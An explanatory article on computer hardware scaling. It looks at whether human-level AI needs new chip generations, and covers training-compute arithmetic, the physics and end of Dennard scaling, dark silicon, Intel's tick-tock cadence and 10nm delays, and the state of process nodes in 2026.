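# Hardware scaling after Dennard scaling and tick-tock, and whether human-level AI needs new chip generations

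## The question and the quantities behind it

Hardware scaling is the growth in computing power that comes from building better chips and from using more of them. For about thirty years, each new generation of chips was denser and faster than the last but drew no more electricity for its size. That ended around 2005, and in 2016 Intel, long the leading manufacturer, gave up its schedule of introducing a new manufacturing process every two years. AI has still advanced quickly, on specialised chips that companies now buy by the hundred thousand. People disagree about whether AI that matches human ability will need better chips than these, or whether more chips and better software will be enough.

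On 31 October 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took questions on Reddit. One user asked whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for human-level AI, was achievable "with known hardware or will it take something entirely different". Altman's full answer, reproduced in AIwire's *Sam Altman Says No GPT-5 This Year in Reddit AMA*, was "We believe it is achievable with current hardware."

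Tangermann, in *Sam Altman Says AGI Is "Achievable With Current Hardware"*, called Altman's statement fairly empty because Altman did not say what "current hardware" meant. Tangermann compared it with Elon Musk's old promise that Tesla's cars already had the hardware to drive themselves. Tesla later removed the promise from its website, and Musk admitted that even the newest cars might fall short. The comparison is only partly fair, because the operator of a data centre can add a thousand more computers, which a car's owner cannot do.

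The user contrasted known hardware with "something entirely different", so Altman was denying the need for a new kind of machine. Neither mentioned the next generation of ordinary AI chips. Altman was also not claiming that OpenAI had enough chips. In the same session, Altman complained of "a lot of limitations" in allocating the company's computing power, which kept it from releasing as many models at once as it wanted. Windows Central's *Sam Altman believes AGI is "achievable with current hardware"* reported the remark alongside a $7 trillion plan, attributed to Altman, for 36 semiconductor plants and additional data centres. These positions are compatible, because present chips can be a good enough kind of hardware even if the world has far too few of them.

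### Three claims in one sentence

People have drawn at least three claims from Altman's answer. The running claim is that chips already on sale could run a human-level system once one exists. The training claim is that a developer could train such a system on an affordable number of those chips in a reasonable time. The timing claim is that someone will do so before the next generation of chips is in wide use.

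The timing claim is the strongest. It entails the training claim, since a system that appears before the new chips are in use must have been trained on older ones. The training claim entails most of the running claim, because a developer who trains a model must have run it on the same machines, though not necessarily served it cheaply to millions of people. The weaker claims don't entail the stronger ones. Present chips might be able to run a model that nobody could afford to train on them. They might also be adequate for training while researchers need another twenty years to find the right method, and by then better chips will be on sale.

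Altman's dates do not fit the timing claim well. A month before the Reddit session, he had written that superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, was possible in "a few thousand days" (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days' away*). Three thousand days is a little over eight years, long enough for several generations of chips. Some coverage then conflated the two statements. The headline of TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5 won't be coming in 2025, according to Sam Altman* described superintelligence, not AGI, as achievable on today's hardware. A participant's summary on OpenAI's forum, *Reddit AMA with Sam Altman, Kevin Weil, Srinivas Narayanan, and Mark Chen* (2024), recorded that a breakthrough in model architecture might help in reaching AGI. If so, whether today's hardware is sufficient depends on software that did not yet exist.

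### What counts as human-level

"AGI" is no better defined than "current hardware". OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", while OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes it as systems "generally smarter than humans". The survey *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked about machines that could do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers", whether or not anyone adopted them. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) used a well-educated adult as the standard and adapted human intelligence tests in ten areas, leaving out physical skills. They scored OpenAI's GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%, and gave both models zero for storing new long-term memories. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google takes a permissive view. He told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI"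 is imminent*, that "we got AGI when we started to have language". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed journalists to "the AGI era" at the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, noted that Brockman also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that 'AGI has arrived'* reports that GPT-6 Astra was developed on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips.

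The same system can count as AGI under one of these definitions and not under another. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that AI is already AGI because it beats an educated adult at many tasks. The evidence supported the claim only under a definition based on task performance. It did not support the claim under definitions based on psychological testing or speed of learning, and there was too little evidence about jobs to decide under the economic definitions.

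The choice of definition also partly determines whether new chips are needed. If Agüera y Arcas is right, the chips of 2023 were sufficient. The survey's definition includes the phrase "more cheaply", so whether a system counts as AGI depends partly on the price of chips and electricity. A system that could do every job but cost ten times a worker's wage would not qualify, though it might if new chips lowered that cost enough. Raising the long-term memory score from zero may depend more on a new method than on faster arithmetic.

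### Chips, training and running

A transistor is a microscopic electrical switch, and a modern chip does its arithmetic by combining billions of them. A process node is a generation of the technology used to manufacture transistors. Node names such as 5nm and 3nm once referred to a real length on the chip but no longer match any measurable feature. A chip generation is a family of products from one designer, such as Nvidia's Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin. A new chip generation does not always use a new node. The Taiwanese firm TSMC, which manufactures Nvidia's chips, made Blackwell with a refined version of the process it had used for Hopper.

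Accelerators are chips designed for the arithmetic that AI needs, which is mostly multiplying very large tables of numbers. They do many thousands of similar multiplications at once, whereas an ordinary processor works quickly through varied instructions, a few at a time. The best-known examples are Nvidia's data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units, named for their original use) and Google's TPUs.

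The unit of work is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which Filan (2024), in *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI*, describes as one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Strictly, these are numbers that can have a fractional part. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. Chips often multiply and add in a single step. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI, counts that step as two FLOP because chipmakers usually do so in their specifications. Counting it as one would make the result too low by a factor of two.

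Current AI models are networks with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In training, a computer feeds the network text in small pieces called tokens, has it predict what comes next (the forward pass), and then works backwards to find how each parameter should change to improve the prediction (the backward pass). It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Running the finished model takes only the forward pass.

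By the rule of thumb in Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a forward pass takes about two FLOP per parameter for each token, and a backward pass takes about four. Training therefore takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, and running the model takes about two. The European Commission (2025) uses the same rule in its guidelines on the EU's AI Act, and applies it to a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens of training text, which gives 6 × 3.8 billion × 3.3 trillion ≈ 7.5 × 10²² FLOP.

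Running a model with 100 billion parameters takes 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, so an accelerator with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s could in principle produce 5,000 tokens a second. In practice it produces far fewer, because it sits idle for much of the time while parameters arrive from memory. An index that Epoch AI released in November 2026, listed in its *Our latest work*, rates chips for running models by their memory and their links to other chips as well as by FLOP/s. The running claim and the training claim therefore depend on somewhat different properties of a chip.

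### The compute identity

Training compute, the total number of operations that go into a model, is the product of four quantities:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that a training run achieves. Epoch AI puts it at 30–50% for large runs, because chips wait for memory and for one another. The European Commission gives the same formula and applies it to a real case. It assumes 50% utilisation for 370,000 hours of chip time on Nvidia's H100, a Hopper chip with a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s, and gets a total of 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

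A chip's peak speed depends on how many bits it uses for each number. An H100 works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. The Commission and Epoch AI count every operation equally, whatever its precision, so a developer who switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers can record about twice the training compute on the same chip in the same time.

For example, a company that runs 100,000 accelerators, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, at 40% utilisation for 10 million seconds (116 days) performs 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* puts GPT-4 at around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a twentieth as much, which this company could repeat in about six days. The first model that Epoch AI estimated at more than 10²⁶ FLOP was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025. Such estimates are rough. The one for GPT-4 is based on secondhand reports, and Epoch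 AI's usual margin for estimates of that type is a factor of 31 in either direction.

Training compute does not reflect that researchers keep finding ways to reach a given level of performance with fewer operations. Effective compute adjusts for this by multiplying training compute by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference year. If the same performance now takes a third of the operations it took in the reference year, the gain is 3 and the company's run has an effective compute of 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

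If a new chip generation has 2.5 times the peak speed of the previous one and the company cannot get it, the company would have to find the same 2.5-fold gain elsewhere to keep up.

| Factor | In the example | To match the new chip | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 100,000 | 250,000 | Money, electricity, supply |
| Time | 116 days | 289 days | Rivals finish first; methods go out of date |
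| Utilisation | 40% | 100% | No real run comes close |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3 | 7.5 | Nobody can order a discovery |

Utilisation has a ceiling, so it can close only part of the gap. The other three have no such fixed limit, and in recent years developers have relied heavily on two of them, using more chips and training for longer. Epoch AI found that in leading models since 2018, the number of chips rose by a factor of 1.69 a year, the length of training runs by 1.53 and the speed of each chip by 1.41, while total training compute grew about 4.2-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, faster chips supplied roughly a quarter of that growth.

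New chips contribute more than that quarter, because the factors are not independent. Besides raising peak speed, a new generation usually performs more operations per dollar and per watt, so developers can do more computation with the same budget and power supply. Better chips may therefore also explain part of the growth in the number of chips that developers can afford and power. Better memory and faster links can raise utilisation too. The company in the example would need about two and a half times the electricity to run 250,000 of its old chips, while a rival would probably need less than that to do the same work with 100,000 new ones. A new generation does not directly improve algorithmic efficiency, and it does not add to the time available for training. If the best chips stayed as they are, all further growth in effective compute would have to come from money, time and research,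 and the training claim depends on how much growth they could supply.

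## Dennard scaling and why it ended

Until the mid-2000s, peak speed per chip rose with almost every new process node, because smaller transistors switch faster and use less energy. The Computer History Museum's *Scaling of IC Process Design Rules Quantified* traces the study of this effect to Thomas Stanley of RCA in 1962 and to papers from Caltech and IBM in 1972. The industry took notice in 1974, when Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues calculated in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* how a circuit's speed and power change if all its dimensions and voltages shrink by the same factor. Engineers call the result Dennard scaling.

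### The 1974 rule

A transistor of the kind that Dennard's team studied has three terminals: the source, the drain and the gate. A channel of silicon runs between the source and the drain, and the gate lies above it on a thin layer of insulation. When the gate voltage is above a level called the threshold voltage, current flows through the channel and the transistor is on; below that level, it is off.

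Dennard and colleagues divided every dimension by a factor κ (the Greek letter kappa), including the thickness of the insulation. They also divided all voltages by κ, and they raised by κ the concentration of the impurities that control how silicon conducts. Since voltage and distance shrink together, the electric field inside the transistor stays the same, and the small transistor works as a scale model of the large one. The effects on a chip follow in four steps:

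1. Length and width both fall to 1/κ of their old values, so a transistor takes up 1/κ² of its former area and κ² times as many fit on the chip.
2. Capacitance, the charge that a component holds per volt, depends on its area divided by the thickness of its insulation. It falls to (1/κ²) ÷ (1/κ) = 1/κ.
3. The delay of a switch is capacitance × voltage ÷ current. All three fall to 1/κ, so the delay does too, and the clock that paces the chip's work can run κ times as fast.
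4. The energy of a switch is proportional to capacitance × voltage². It falls to 1/κ × 1/κ² = 1/κ³.

Power density is the power that a chip uses per unit of area. The National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012) writes it as the product of transistor density, capacitance, clock speed and the square of the voltage:

κ² × 1/κ × κ × 1/κ² = 1

κ has typically been about 1.4 per generation. A new chip of the same size then has 1.96 times as many transistors, its clock runs 1.4 times as fast, and each switching operation uses 36% as much energy. The chip can therefore do 2.7 times as much switching per second with the same power and cooling.

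The IBM team tested the rule by making transistors at two scales that differed by a factor of κ = 5. The insulation was 100 nanometres thick in the larger transistors and 20 in the smaller ones. When the team rescaled the smaller transistors' voltages and currents by a factor of five, the two sets of measurements nearly coincided, though Dennard and colleagues thought the exact match in current was partly luck.

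They also reported two things that do not improve as chips shrink. A thinner wire has more resistance, so a signal takes just as long to travel along a scaled-down wire, even though the transistors at its ends are faster. The current that leaks through a transistor when it is off also does not shrink as the rule requires. This leakage worried designers of memory chips in 1974, because those chips store data as tiny charges that can leak away. Thirty years later, leakage ended Dennard scaling for every kind of chip.

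In the meantime the rule was very successful. In *A 30 Year Retrospective on Dennard's MOSFET Scaling Paper* (2007), Bohr, of Intel, described the 1974 paper as a roadmap that gave the industry predictable improvements. New generations arrived about every three years in the 1970s and 1980s, and about every two years after that.

### How closely real chips followed it

Chips did not always follow the rule that each generation draws no more power for its size. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, supply voltages stayed at 5 volts because new chips had to work with existing equipment. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues counted four generations at that voltage in their 2005 paper, *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*. Manufacturers could tolerate the higher power use because they had just moved to CMOS, a type of circuit that used about a tenth as much power as its predecessor.

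From the mid-1990s, voltages fell roughly in step with dimensions, but designers were doubling clock speeds about every generation, while Dennard scaling allows only a 1.4-fold increase. They did this by splitting the chip's work into shorter steps and improving the circuits. Horowitz and colleagues estimate that power density rose about 30-fold, which left little room for hotter chips when voltages stopped falling. By the mid-2000s, even high-end servers had reached their power limits, according to *Dark Memory and Accelerator-Rich System Optimization in the Dark Silicon Era* (2016).

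### Five generations at a fixed voltage

If dimensions keep shrinking by a factor of 1.4 but the voltage stays fixed, the last term in the formula becomes 1, and power density rises by a factor of κ² × 1/κ × κ × 1 = κ², almost doubling, in each generation. If designers also hold the clock speed fixed, power density rises by a factor of κ² × 1/κ × 1 × 1 = κ.

| Change with κ = 1.4 | Dennard scaling | Fixed voltage | Fixed voltage and clock |
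|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit of area | × 1.96 | × 1.96 | × 1.96 |
| Clock speed | × 1.4 | × 1.4 | × 1 |
| Energy per switch | × 0.36 | × 0.71 | × 0.71 |
| Power density, one generation | × 1 | × 1.96 | × 1.4 |
| Power density, five generations | × 1 | × 29 | × 5.4 |

Dennard, Cai and Kumar (2006), in *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions*, projected that power density would quadruple over two generations, as the fixed-voltage column implies. After five generations, a 100-watt chip would use 2,900 watts. No desktop computer or ordinary server could have removed that much heat from a chip of a few square centimetres.

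Keeping the clock speed constant reduces the figure to 540 watts, which is still far too much. Small cuts in voltage made up most of the difference. *Trends in Processor Architecture* (2018) puts the actual fall in voltage at about 15% per generation, where Dennard's rule needs 30%. With a 15% cut, the square of the voltage falls to 0.72 of its old value. Power density then rises about 1.4-fold per generation if the clock speeds up as before, but only 1.01-fold if it doesn't. A designer with a fixed power budget could therefore use all the new transistors or raise the clock speed, but not both.

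Even 15% may be too high for the later years. *The Rise and Fall of Dark Silicon* (Hardavellas, 2012) reported that a tenfold increase in transistors over a decade came with a total voltage drop of only 30%. If all the extra transistors came from shrinking and clock speed stayed constant, power density would have grown by about 55% in that decade.

### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor that is off still passes a little current. The gate voltage sets the height of an energy barrier between source and drain, and most electrons cannot cross the barrier when it is high. But heat gives electrons a range of energies, and a few always have enough. Their number falls exponentially as the barrier rises. In an ideal transistor, the current drops tenfold for every reduction in gate voltage of

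(kT/q) × ln 10

where k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, T is the absolute temperature and q is the charge of an electron. At room temperature kT/q is about 26 millivolts and ln 10 is about 2.3, so the result is about 60 millivolts. Nothing in the expression depends on the size of the transistor. Only cooling would lower it, and Dennard and colleagues had already pointed out in 1974 that cooling the chip in proportion would upset the rest of their scaling relationships.

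The commercial transistor that Dennard's team started from had a threshold of about 2 volts. At room temperature, an ideal transistor's leakage falls tenfold for every 60 millivolts of threshold, so leakage of this kind was negligible. At a threshold of 0.4 volts, it is about five million times smaller than the current at the threshold. One more generation of Dennard scaling would lower the threshold to 0.29 volts and the ratio to about 60,000, raising leakage 80-fold. Real transistors in a hot chip switch off less sharply. Dennard, Cai and Kumar equated a tenfold change in leakage with about 100 millivolts of threshold. By that figure, the same step raises leakage 14-fold, but from a much higher starting level.

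Designers could keep the threshold voltage where it was and lower only the supply voltage. That saves energy, but a transistor's speed depends on how far the supply voltage exceeds the threshold, so the chip slows down. Horowitz and colleagues put the best compromise at leakage power of about 30% of switching power. High-performance chips reached this point at the 90nm node, with supply voltages of 1 to 1.2 volts. Dennard, Cai and Kumar calculated that lowering both voltages in the next generation would have raised total power for the same performance.

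The voltage floor is thus set by practical tradeoffs, and physics would allow a lower one. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014) gives the minimum supply as around 200 millivolts, a fifth of normal practice at the time, and reports that simple circuits run at that voltage. Because switching energy is proportional to the square of voltage, such a circuit would use about 1/25 of the energy per switch. But it would be very slow, and small manufacturing differences between transistors, harmless at 1 volt, would make some parts of the chip much slower than others.

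The insulation under the gate reached its own limit at about the same time. Dennard's rule makes it thinner in every generation, but insulation less than about seven atoms thick leaks significant current, according to *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law*, a February 2026 post on the blog The Shape of Code. Manufacturers solved this in 2007 with new insulating materials such as hafnium oxide, which let the gate control the channel equally well through a thicker layer. Transistors could then keep shrinking, but the 60-millivolt limit remained, so voltages stayed near 1 volt.

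Dennard scaling ended gradually, so writers date its end differently. Horowitz and colleagues saw voltages begin to stall at the 130nm node, and even earlier in the fastest processors. *Thermodynamic Computing* (2019) gives 2005 and The Shape of Code gives 2007. Computer buyers could see the change in clock speeds, which stopped climbing in those years.

### Flat clocks and more cores

Processors made at the 45nm node ran at 3 GHz, or three billion clock cycles a second, in 2008. In 2022, several nodes later, the limit was only 5 to 6 GHz, according to *Technologies and Computing Paradigms* (2022). Clock speeds had at most doubled in 14 years, though they had previously doubled with each generation.

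The end of Dennard scaling most affected programs that run one instruction after another. Processor performance grew by more than 50% a year from about 1985 to the early 2000s, according to a graph by the computer scientists John Hennessy and David Patterson, reproduced on a blog of the chip-design company Cadence. Performance on a single sequence of instructions has kept rising since, but Rupp, who extended a well-known chart of processor data to 40 years, described the increase as slight.

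Manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processors, or cores, on one chip. This saves power because a slower core can run at a lower voltage. If halving the clock speed allows a 30% cut in voltage, two half-speed cores do the same work as one full-speed core with 2 × 0.5 × 0.7² = 49% of the power. The saving depends on software dividing its work between the cores, which much software could not do.

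Amdahl's law states the difficulty exactly. If a share s of a program's work has to run in sequence, N cores speed the program up by

1 ÷ (s + (1 − s)/N)

Hennessy (2020) dated the multicore era to 2005–2017 and gave two reasons why adding cores could not continue to deliver the old gains. One was the end of Dennard scaling itself, since every active core needs power. The other was Amdahl's law, which says that the sequential part of a program limits how much extra cores can speed it up. With 64 cores, a program that is 1% sequential runs 39 times as fast as on one core, but a program that is 10% sequential runs only 8.8 times as fast, and no number of cores can speed it up more than tenfold.

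### Dark silicon

If voltage and clock speed stay fixed, two generations of shrinking give a chip about four times as many transistors and double its power density. If the power budget does not grow, only half of the chip can run at full speed at once, and engineers call the rest dark silicon.

In *Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling*, Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues (2011) estimated how large the dark share would become. They fixed the cores' total area at 111 square millimetres and their power budget at 125 watts, matching a four-core Intel processor at the 45nm node. They used data on real processors to derive the best trade-offs between a core's speed, area and power, and projected these to later nodes. They then searched for the arrangement of cores that would run 12 parallel test programs fastest.

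Under the industry's optimistic forecast for transistors, 21% of the chip's area would be dark at 22nm and more than half at 8nm. After five generations, the programs would run on average 7.9 times as fast, compared with 32 times if performance had doubled with each generation. Under a more conservative forecast for transistors, they would run 3.7 times as fast.

Lack of power explains only part of these figures. The model stopped adding cores when doubling their number would raise performance by less than 10%, and it counted the remaining area as dark. Eight of the 12 programs could not exceed a tenfold speed-up even with practically unlimited power, because too much of their work was sequential. *AI, Native Supercomputing and The Revival of Moore's Law* (2017) objects that Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues confused a limit of semiconductors with Amdahl's law and "prematurely declared the death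 of parallelism". The charge of confusion is unfair, since they varied power and parallelism separately and reported both results. But their headline percentages combine the two causes and apply to the programs they tested. When they modelled ray tracing, a graphics task that can be divided almost perfectly among cores, the best chip at 8nm had 4,864 cores and only 8% of it was dark.

*Dark Silicon is Sub-Optimal and Avoidable* raises a different objection, that designers can keep every core running by lowering the clock speed alone once the voltage can go no lower. Earlier studies had lowered voltage and clock speed together, then switched cores off at that point. The slower chip is still limited by power, but it gets more work done than a chip with some cores at full speed and others off.

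The study assumed a fixed power budget, but power budgets grew, even in phones. In Semiconductor Engineering's *More Options, Less Dark Silicon*, Rob Aitken of the chip designer Arm observed that mobile chips drew more power than 15 years earlier, thanks to better batteries and a larger area to spread the heat. The study also forecast a typical optimum of under 64 cores for a conventional processor, while Intel's Clearwater Forest, covered in TechInsights' *Microprocessor Report October 2025 Review* (2025), has 288. But Clearwater Forest is built for data centres, which run many separate jobs at once, so its core count is weak evidence about the programs that the study used.

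The power limit was real, and *A 20-Year Retrospective on Power and Thermal Modeling and Management* (2025) still describes chips in which some cores must idle or slow down to stay within their power and heat limits. Designers have used the area that they cannot run all the time for specialised circuits. *Sustainable Hardware Specialization* (Dangi, Bandara and colleagues, 2024) describes chips with tens of small accelerators, each for one kind of task, that switch on only when needed. A specialised circuit does its task with much less energy than a general-purpose core and uses almost no power when idle, but it adds to the environmental impact of making the chip.

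### Moore's law and parallel work

Moore's law is Gordon Moore's observation that the number of transistors on an economical chip doubles at regular intervals. Dennard scaling concerns the power those transistors use. For thirty years the two went together, and much of the press used "Moore's law" for both, as well as for improvements in processor design, a habit that *Thermodynamic Computing* criticises. After 2005, transistor counts kept doubling while clock speed and power levelled off. *Climbing down Charney's ladder* (2020), a paper on computing for climate science, sums this up as "slower arithmetic, but more of it". New process nodes didn't begin to arrive more slowly until about 2015, for manufacturing and cost reasons.

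Transistors continued to shrink after Dennard scaling had stopped, as The Shape of Code's account of the new insulators shows. The post therefore goes too far when it calls Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law, on the grounds that a chip with ever more transistors would otherwise melt. Dennard scaling was necessary for running all the transistors on a chip at rising speed without using more power.

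Highly parallel programs lost less than sequential ones when Dennard scaling ended. With κ = 1.4, Dennard scaling sped up a sequential program 1.4-fold per generation through the faster clock. A perfectly parallel program gained 2.7-fold because it could also use the 1.96 times as many transistors. Without the faster clock, shrinking transistors does not itself speed up the sequential program, though better processor designs may. The parallel program can still gain up to 1.96-fold if the chip can power all its transistors. In 2006, Dennard, Cai and Kumar projected that, with modest voltage cuts, moving from 65nm to 32nm would allow four times as many processors on a chip, each 32% faster, with no increase in total power. Parallel work would then speed up 5.3-fold over the two generations, and sequential work 1.32-fold. This was a best case because it assumed that manufacturers would overcome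 the variation between transistors.

AI is close to fully parallel, because the multiplications that make up most of its arithmetic rarely depend on one another's results. A network's layers must run in order, but each layer contains enough work to use all of a large chip. In the 2011 study, ray tracing is therefore a better guide to AI than the 12 programs in the main test.

Running more transistors in parallel does not recover the energy savings lost when Dennard scaling ended. Over five generations, Dennard scaling would have cut the energy used each time a transistor switches 156-fold, while shrinking transistors at a fixed voltage cuts it only 5.4-fold. An AI developer can spread work over any number of slow transistors, but must still pay for their electricity and remove their heat. Since 2005, designers who wanted much more AI computing per watt have had to get most of it by changing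 how chips do arithmetic.

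## Intel's tick-tock cadence and the slowing of chip manufacturing

After voltages stopped falling, manufacturers could still fit more transistors on a chip with each new node. Intel delivered those transistors on a timetable it called tick-tock. A tick moved an existing processor design to a new process node, and the tock that followed introduced a new design on that node. Customers therefore got new processors about every year, while the factories and design teams each had two years to prepare their next step. WikiChip's *Tick-Tock* dates the model from 2005 to 2016.

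### One change at a time

New processes and new designs both have early faults. SemiAccurate's *Why Intel’s Tick-Tock model had to die* (2013) explains that Intel alternated them so that it would not face both sets of faults at once. Suppose a new process and a new design each have an independent 20% chance of causing a delay. A product that depends on both will be late 36% of the time (1 − 0.8²), compared with 20% for a product that depends on only one. Alternating also made faults easier to trace. If a design had already sold in the millions on the old node and its smaller version failed, engineers could suspect the process first.

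| Process | Tick: older design, new process | Tock: new design, same process |
|---|---|---|
| 65nm | 2006, Cedar Mill | 2006, Core |
| 45nm | 2007, Penryn | 2008, Nehalem |
| 32nm | 2010, Westmere | 2011, Sandy Bridge |
| 22nm | 2012, Ivy Bridge | 2013, Haswell |
| 14nm | 2014, Broadwell | 2015, Skylake |

The server processors listed in SQLskills' *A SQL Server Hardware Tidbit a Day* followed the same sequence. Cutress (2016), in *Intel’s ‘Tick-Tock’ Seemingly Dead, Becomes ‘Process-Architecture-Optimization’*, notes that Intel kept sockets compatible for two generations, which gave business customers some stability.

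The schedule's one weakness was that Intel's engineers made each new design for a particular process, so a very late tick also delayed the tock after it.

### Three years late at 10nm

In July 2015, Intel's chief executive, Brian Krzanich, told investors that the moves to 22nm and 14nm had each taken closer to two and a half years than two. Poor yield, meaning that too few of the chips on each silicon wafer worked, delayed mass production at 14nm by a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel 14A defect density is dropping faster than the company expected* (2026). Krzanich also said that 10nm chips, due in 2016, would not arrive until the second half of 2017, and that Intel would fill the gap with a third family of 14nm processors, Kaby Lake.

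Intel confirmed the change in its annual report for 2015 (*Form 10-K*). It expected to "lengthen the amount of time" it used its 14nm and 10nm processes, while still releasing new products every year. Intel defined Moore's law as a doubling about every two years but gave its own interval between processes as "two to three years".

Under the new process-architecture-optimization model, Intel would introduce a new process, then a new design, then refine both. Wikipedia's *Process–architecture–optimization model* describes this as a three-year cycle and says Intel adopted it because of the rising cost of each shrink. The planned slowdown was modest, from two years per process to three.

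Intel took five years to move from 14nm to 10nm. In 2018 it shipped a single 10nm laptop processor, with two cores and its graphics disabled, and it did not ship 10nm chips in quantity until late 2019. Until then, Intel kept selling 14nm processors with essentially the same cores as Skylake, because its next core design required the 10nm process. In 2021, seven years after 14nm entered production, Intel released Rocket Lake, a 14nm processor with a core adapted from a 10nm design.

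Intel had tried to do too much in one step, aiming for 2.7 times as many transistors per unit of area as at 14nm, when a normal step roughly doubles the number. The equipment of the time could not print the smallest features in one exposure, so some layers needed several, and each exposure added chances for error. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints with light of a much shorter wavelength, would have reduced the number of exposures, but it was not ready.

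But the lack of EUV does not explain the whole delay. TSMC's first 7nm process, which had a density similar to Intel's 10nm, also did not use EUV, and it reached volume production in 2018. TSMC had split the move from 16nm into two steps, using a short-lived 10nm process in between. Intel introduced new designs and new processes separately, but it put too many changes into the 10nm process at once.

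Intel lost its lead because of the delay. In March 2016, Cutress still thought Intel was ahead, because it was making 14nm chips larger than 400 square millimetres, while Samsung and TSMC had only recently begun to sell phone chips of about 100 square millimetres on comparable processes. By the time 10nm worked, TSMC had caught up. The 10nm process eventually became useful. Intel renamed a refined version Intel 7, and Intel 7 output was still exceeding internal targets in the second quarter of 2026, according to Digital Trends' *Intel just pulled its 14A production schedule forward by a year* (2026).

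### Process nodes in late 2026

The newest processes replace FinFETs with gate-all-around transistors. In a FinFET, the channel is an upright fin with the gate on three sides. In a gate-all-around transistor, the gate surrounds the channel, which reduces leakage. Manufacturers are also moving the power wiring to the back of the wafer, which leaves more room on the front for signal wiring.

Intel introduced a new transistor and power wiring on the back of the chip together in its 18A process. TSMC introduced them separately, with the new transistor in its 2nm process, N2, and the power wiring in A16. TSMC's approach resembles tick-tock applied to manufacturing, and so far it has gone more smoothly. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, reported good yield before N2 entered volume production in the last quarter of 2025, according to Jacobs's *TSMC's 2nm N2 process officially enters volume production*.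 Lip-Bu Tan said 18A's yield was "horrible" when he became Intel's chief executive in March 2025. In HotHardware's *Intel Teases Panther Lake Launch As 18A Chip Yield Update Shows Strength* (2025), Intel's John Pitzer contrasted 18A's two major changes with the next process, 14A, which only refines them. Two companies are too few to establish whether separating the changes made the difference, and Intel had other troubles in those years, including the cancellation of the process before 18A.

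Intel has made laptop processors on 18A in volume since the second half of 2025 and now also makes server chips on it. Tan put the yield at 70% in November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer* considers that reasonable for a new process, but notes that Tan did not say whether the figure counted all working chips or only those good enough to sell. Tan also announced an unnamed first outside customer for 18A-P, a refined version of 18A. ABC Money's *Intel Lands First External Customer for Its 18A Chips* (2026) is cautious about calling this customer the first, since the trade press had reported a year earlier that Intel would make an AI chip for Microsoft on 18A or 18A-P.

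Intel plans high-volume production on 14A in 2028, a year ahead of its previous schedule. Its chief financial officer, David Zinsner, said in August 2026 that defects were falling faster than on any Intel process since 22nm. Tom's Hardware points out that the comparison is of the rate of improvement, not the number of defects, and that modern inspection equipment may count defects differently.

TSMC is further along with outside customers. N2 supplied 3% of its wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), and 8% in the third, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026). International Business Times Australia's *TSMC Completes 1.6nm A16 Chip Process* (2026) cites a report that TSMC has finished developing A16 and will begin mass production in the fourth quarter.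 The same article says Samsung has postponed its 1.4nm process from 2027 to 2029.

Manufacturers compare each process with one of their own earlier ones. They report the gain as either more speed at the same power or less power at the same speed, and a designer cannot get both gains in full.

| Process | Compared with | Speed at same power | Power at same speed | Density | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
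| TSMC N7 | N16 | up to +30% | −55% | × 3 (logic only) | 2018 |
| TSMC N2 | N3E | +10–15% | −25–30% | × 1.15 | 2025 |
| TSMC A16 | N2P | +8–10% | −15–20% | up to × 1.1 | late 2026 |
| TSMC A14 | N2 | +10–15% | −25–30% | nearly × 1.2 | 2028 |
| Intel 14A | 18A | +15–20% | −25–35% | up to × 1.3 | 2028 |

N3E is TSMC's main 3nm process, and N2P is a refined version of N2. The figures for N7 and A16 come from TSMC's description of its processes, and those for A14 come from its July 2026 earnings call. International Business Times Australia's *Intel Says 14A Chip Defect Reduction Is Its Best Progress* (2026) lists Intel's targets for 14A, which nobody can yet check on finished chips. For 18A, Intel advertises up to 15% more performance per watt and 30% more density than its previous process, Intel 3. These figures all depend on what the manufacturer chooses to measure. TSMC's paper on A16, summarised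 by the VLSI Symposium (2026), used a general-purpose Arm processor core, so an AI accelerator may gain more or less.

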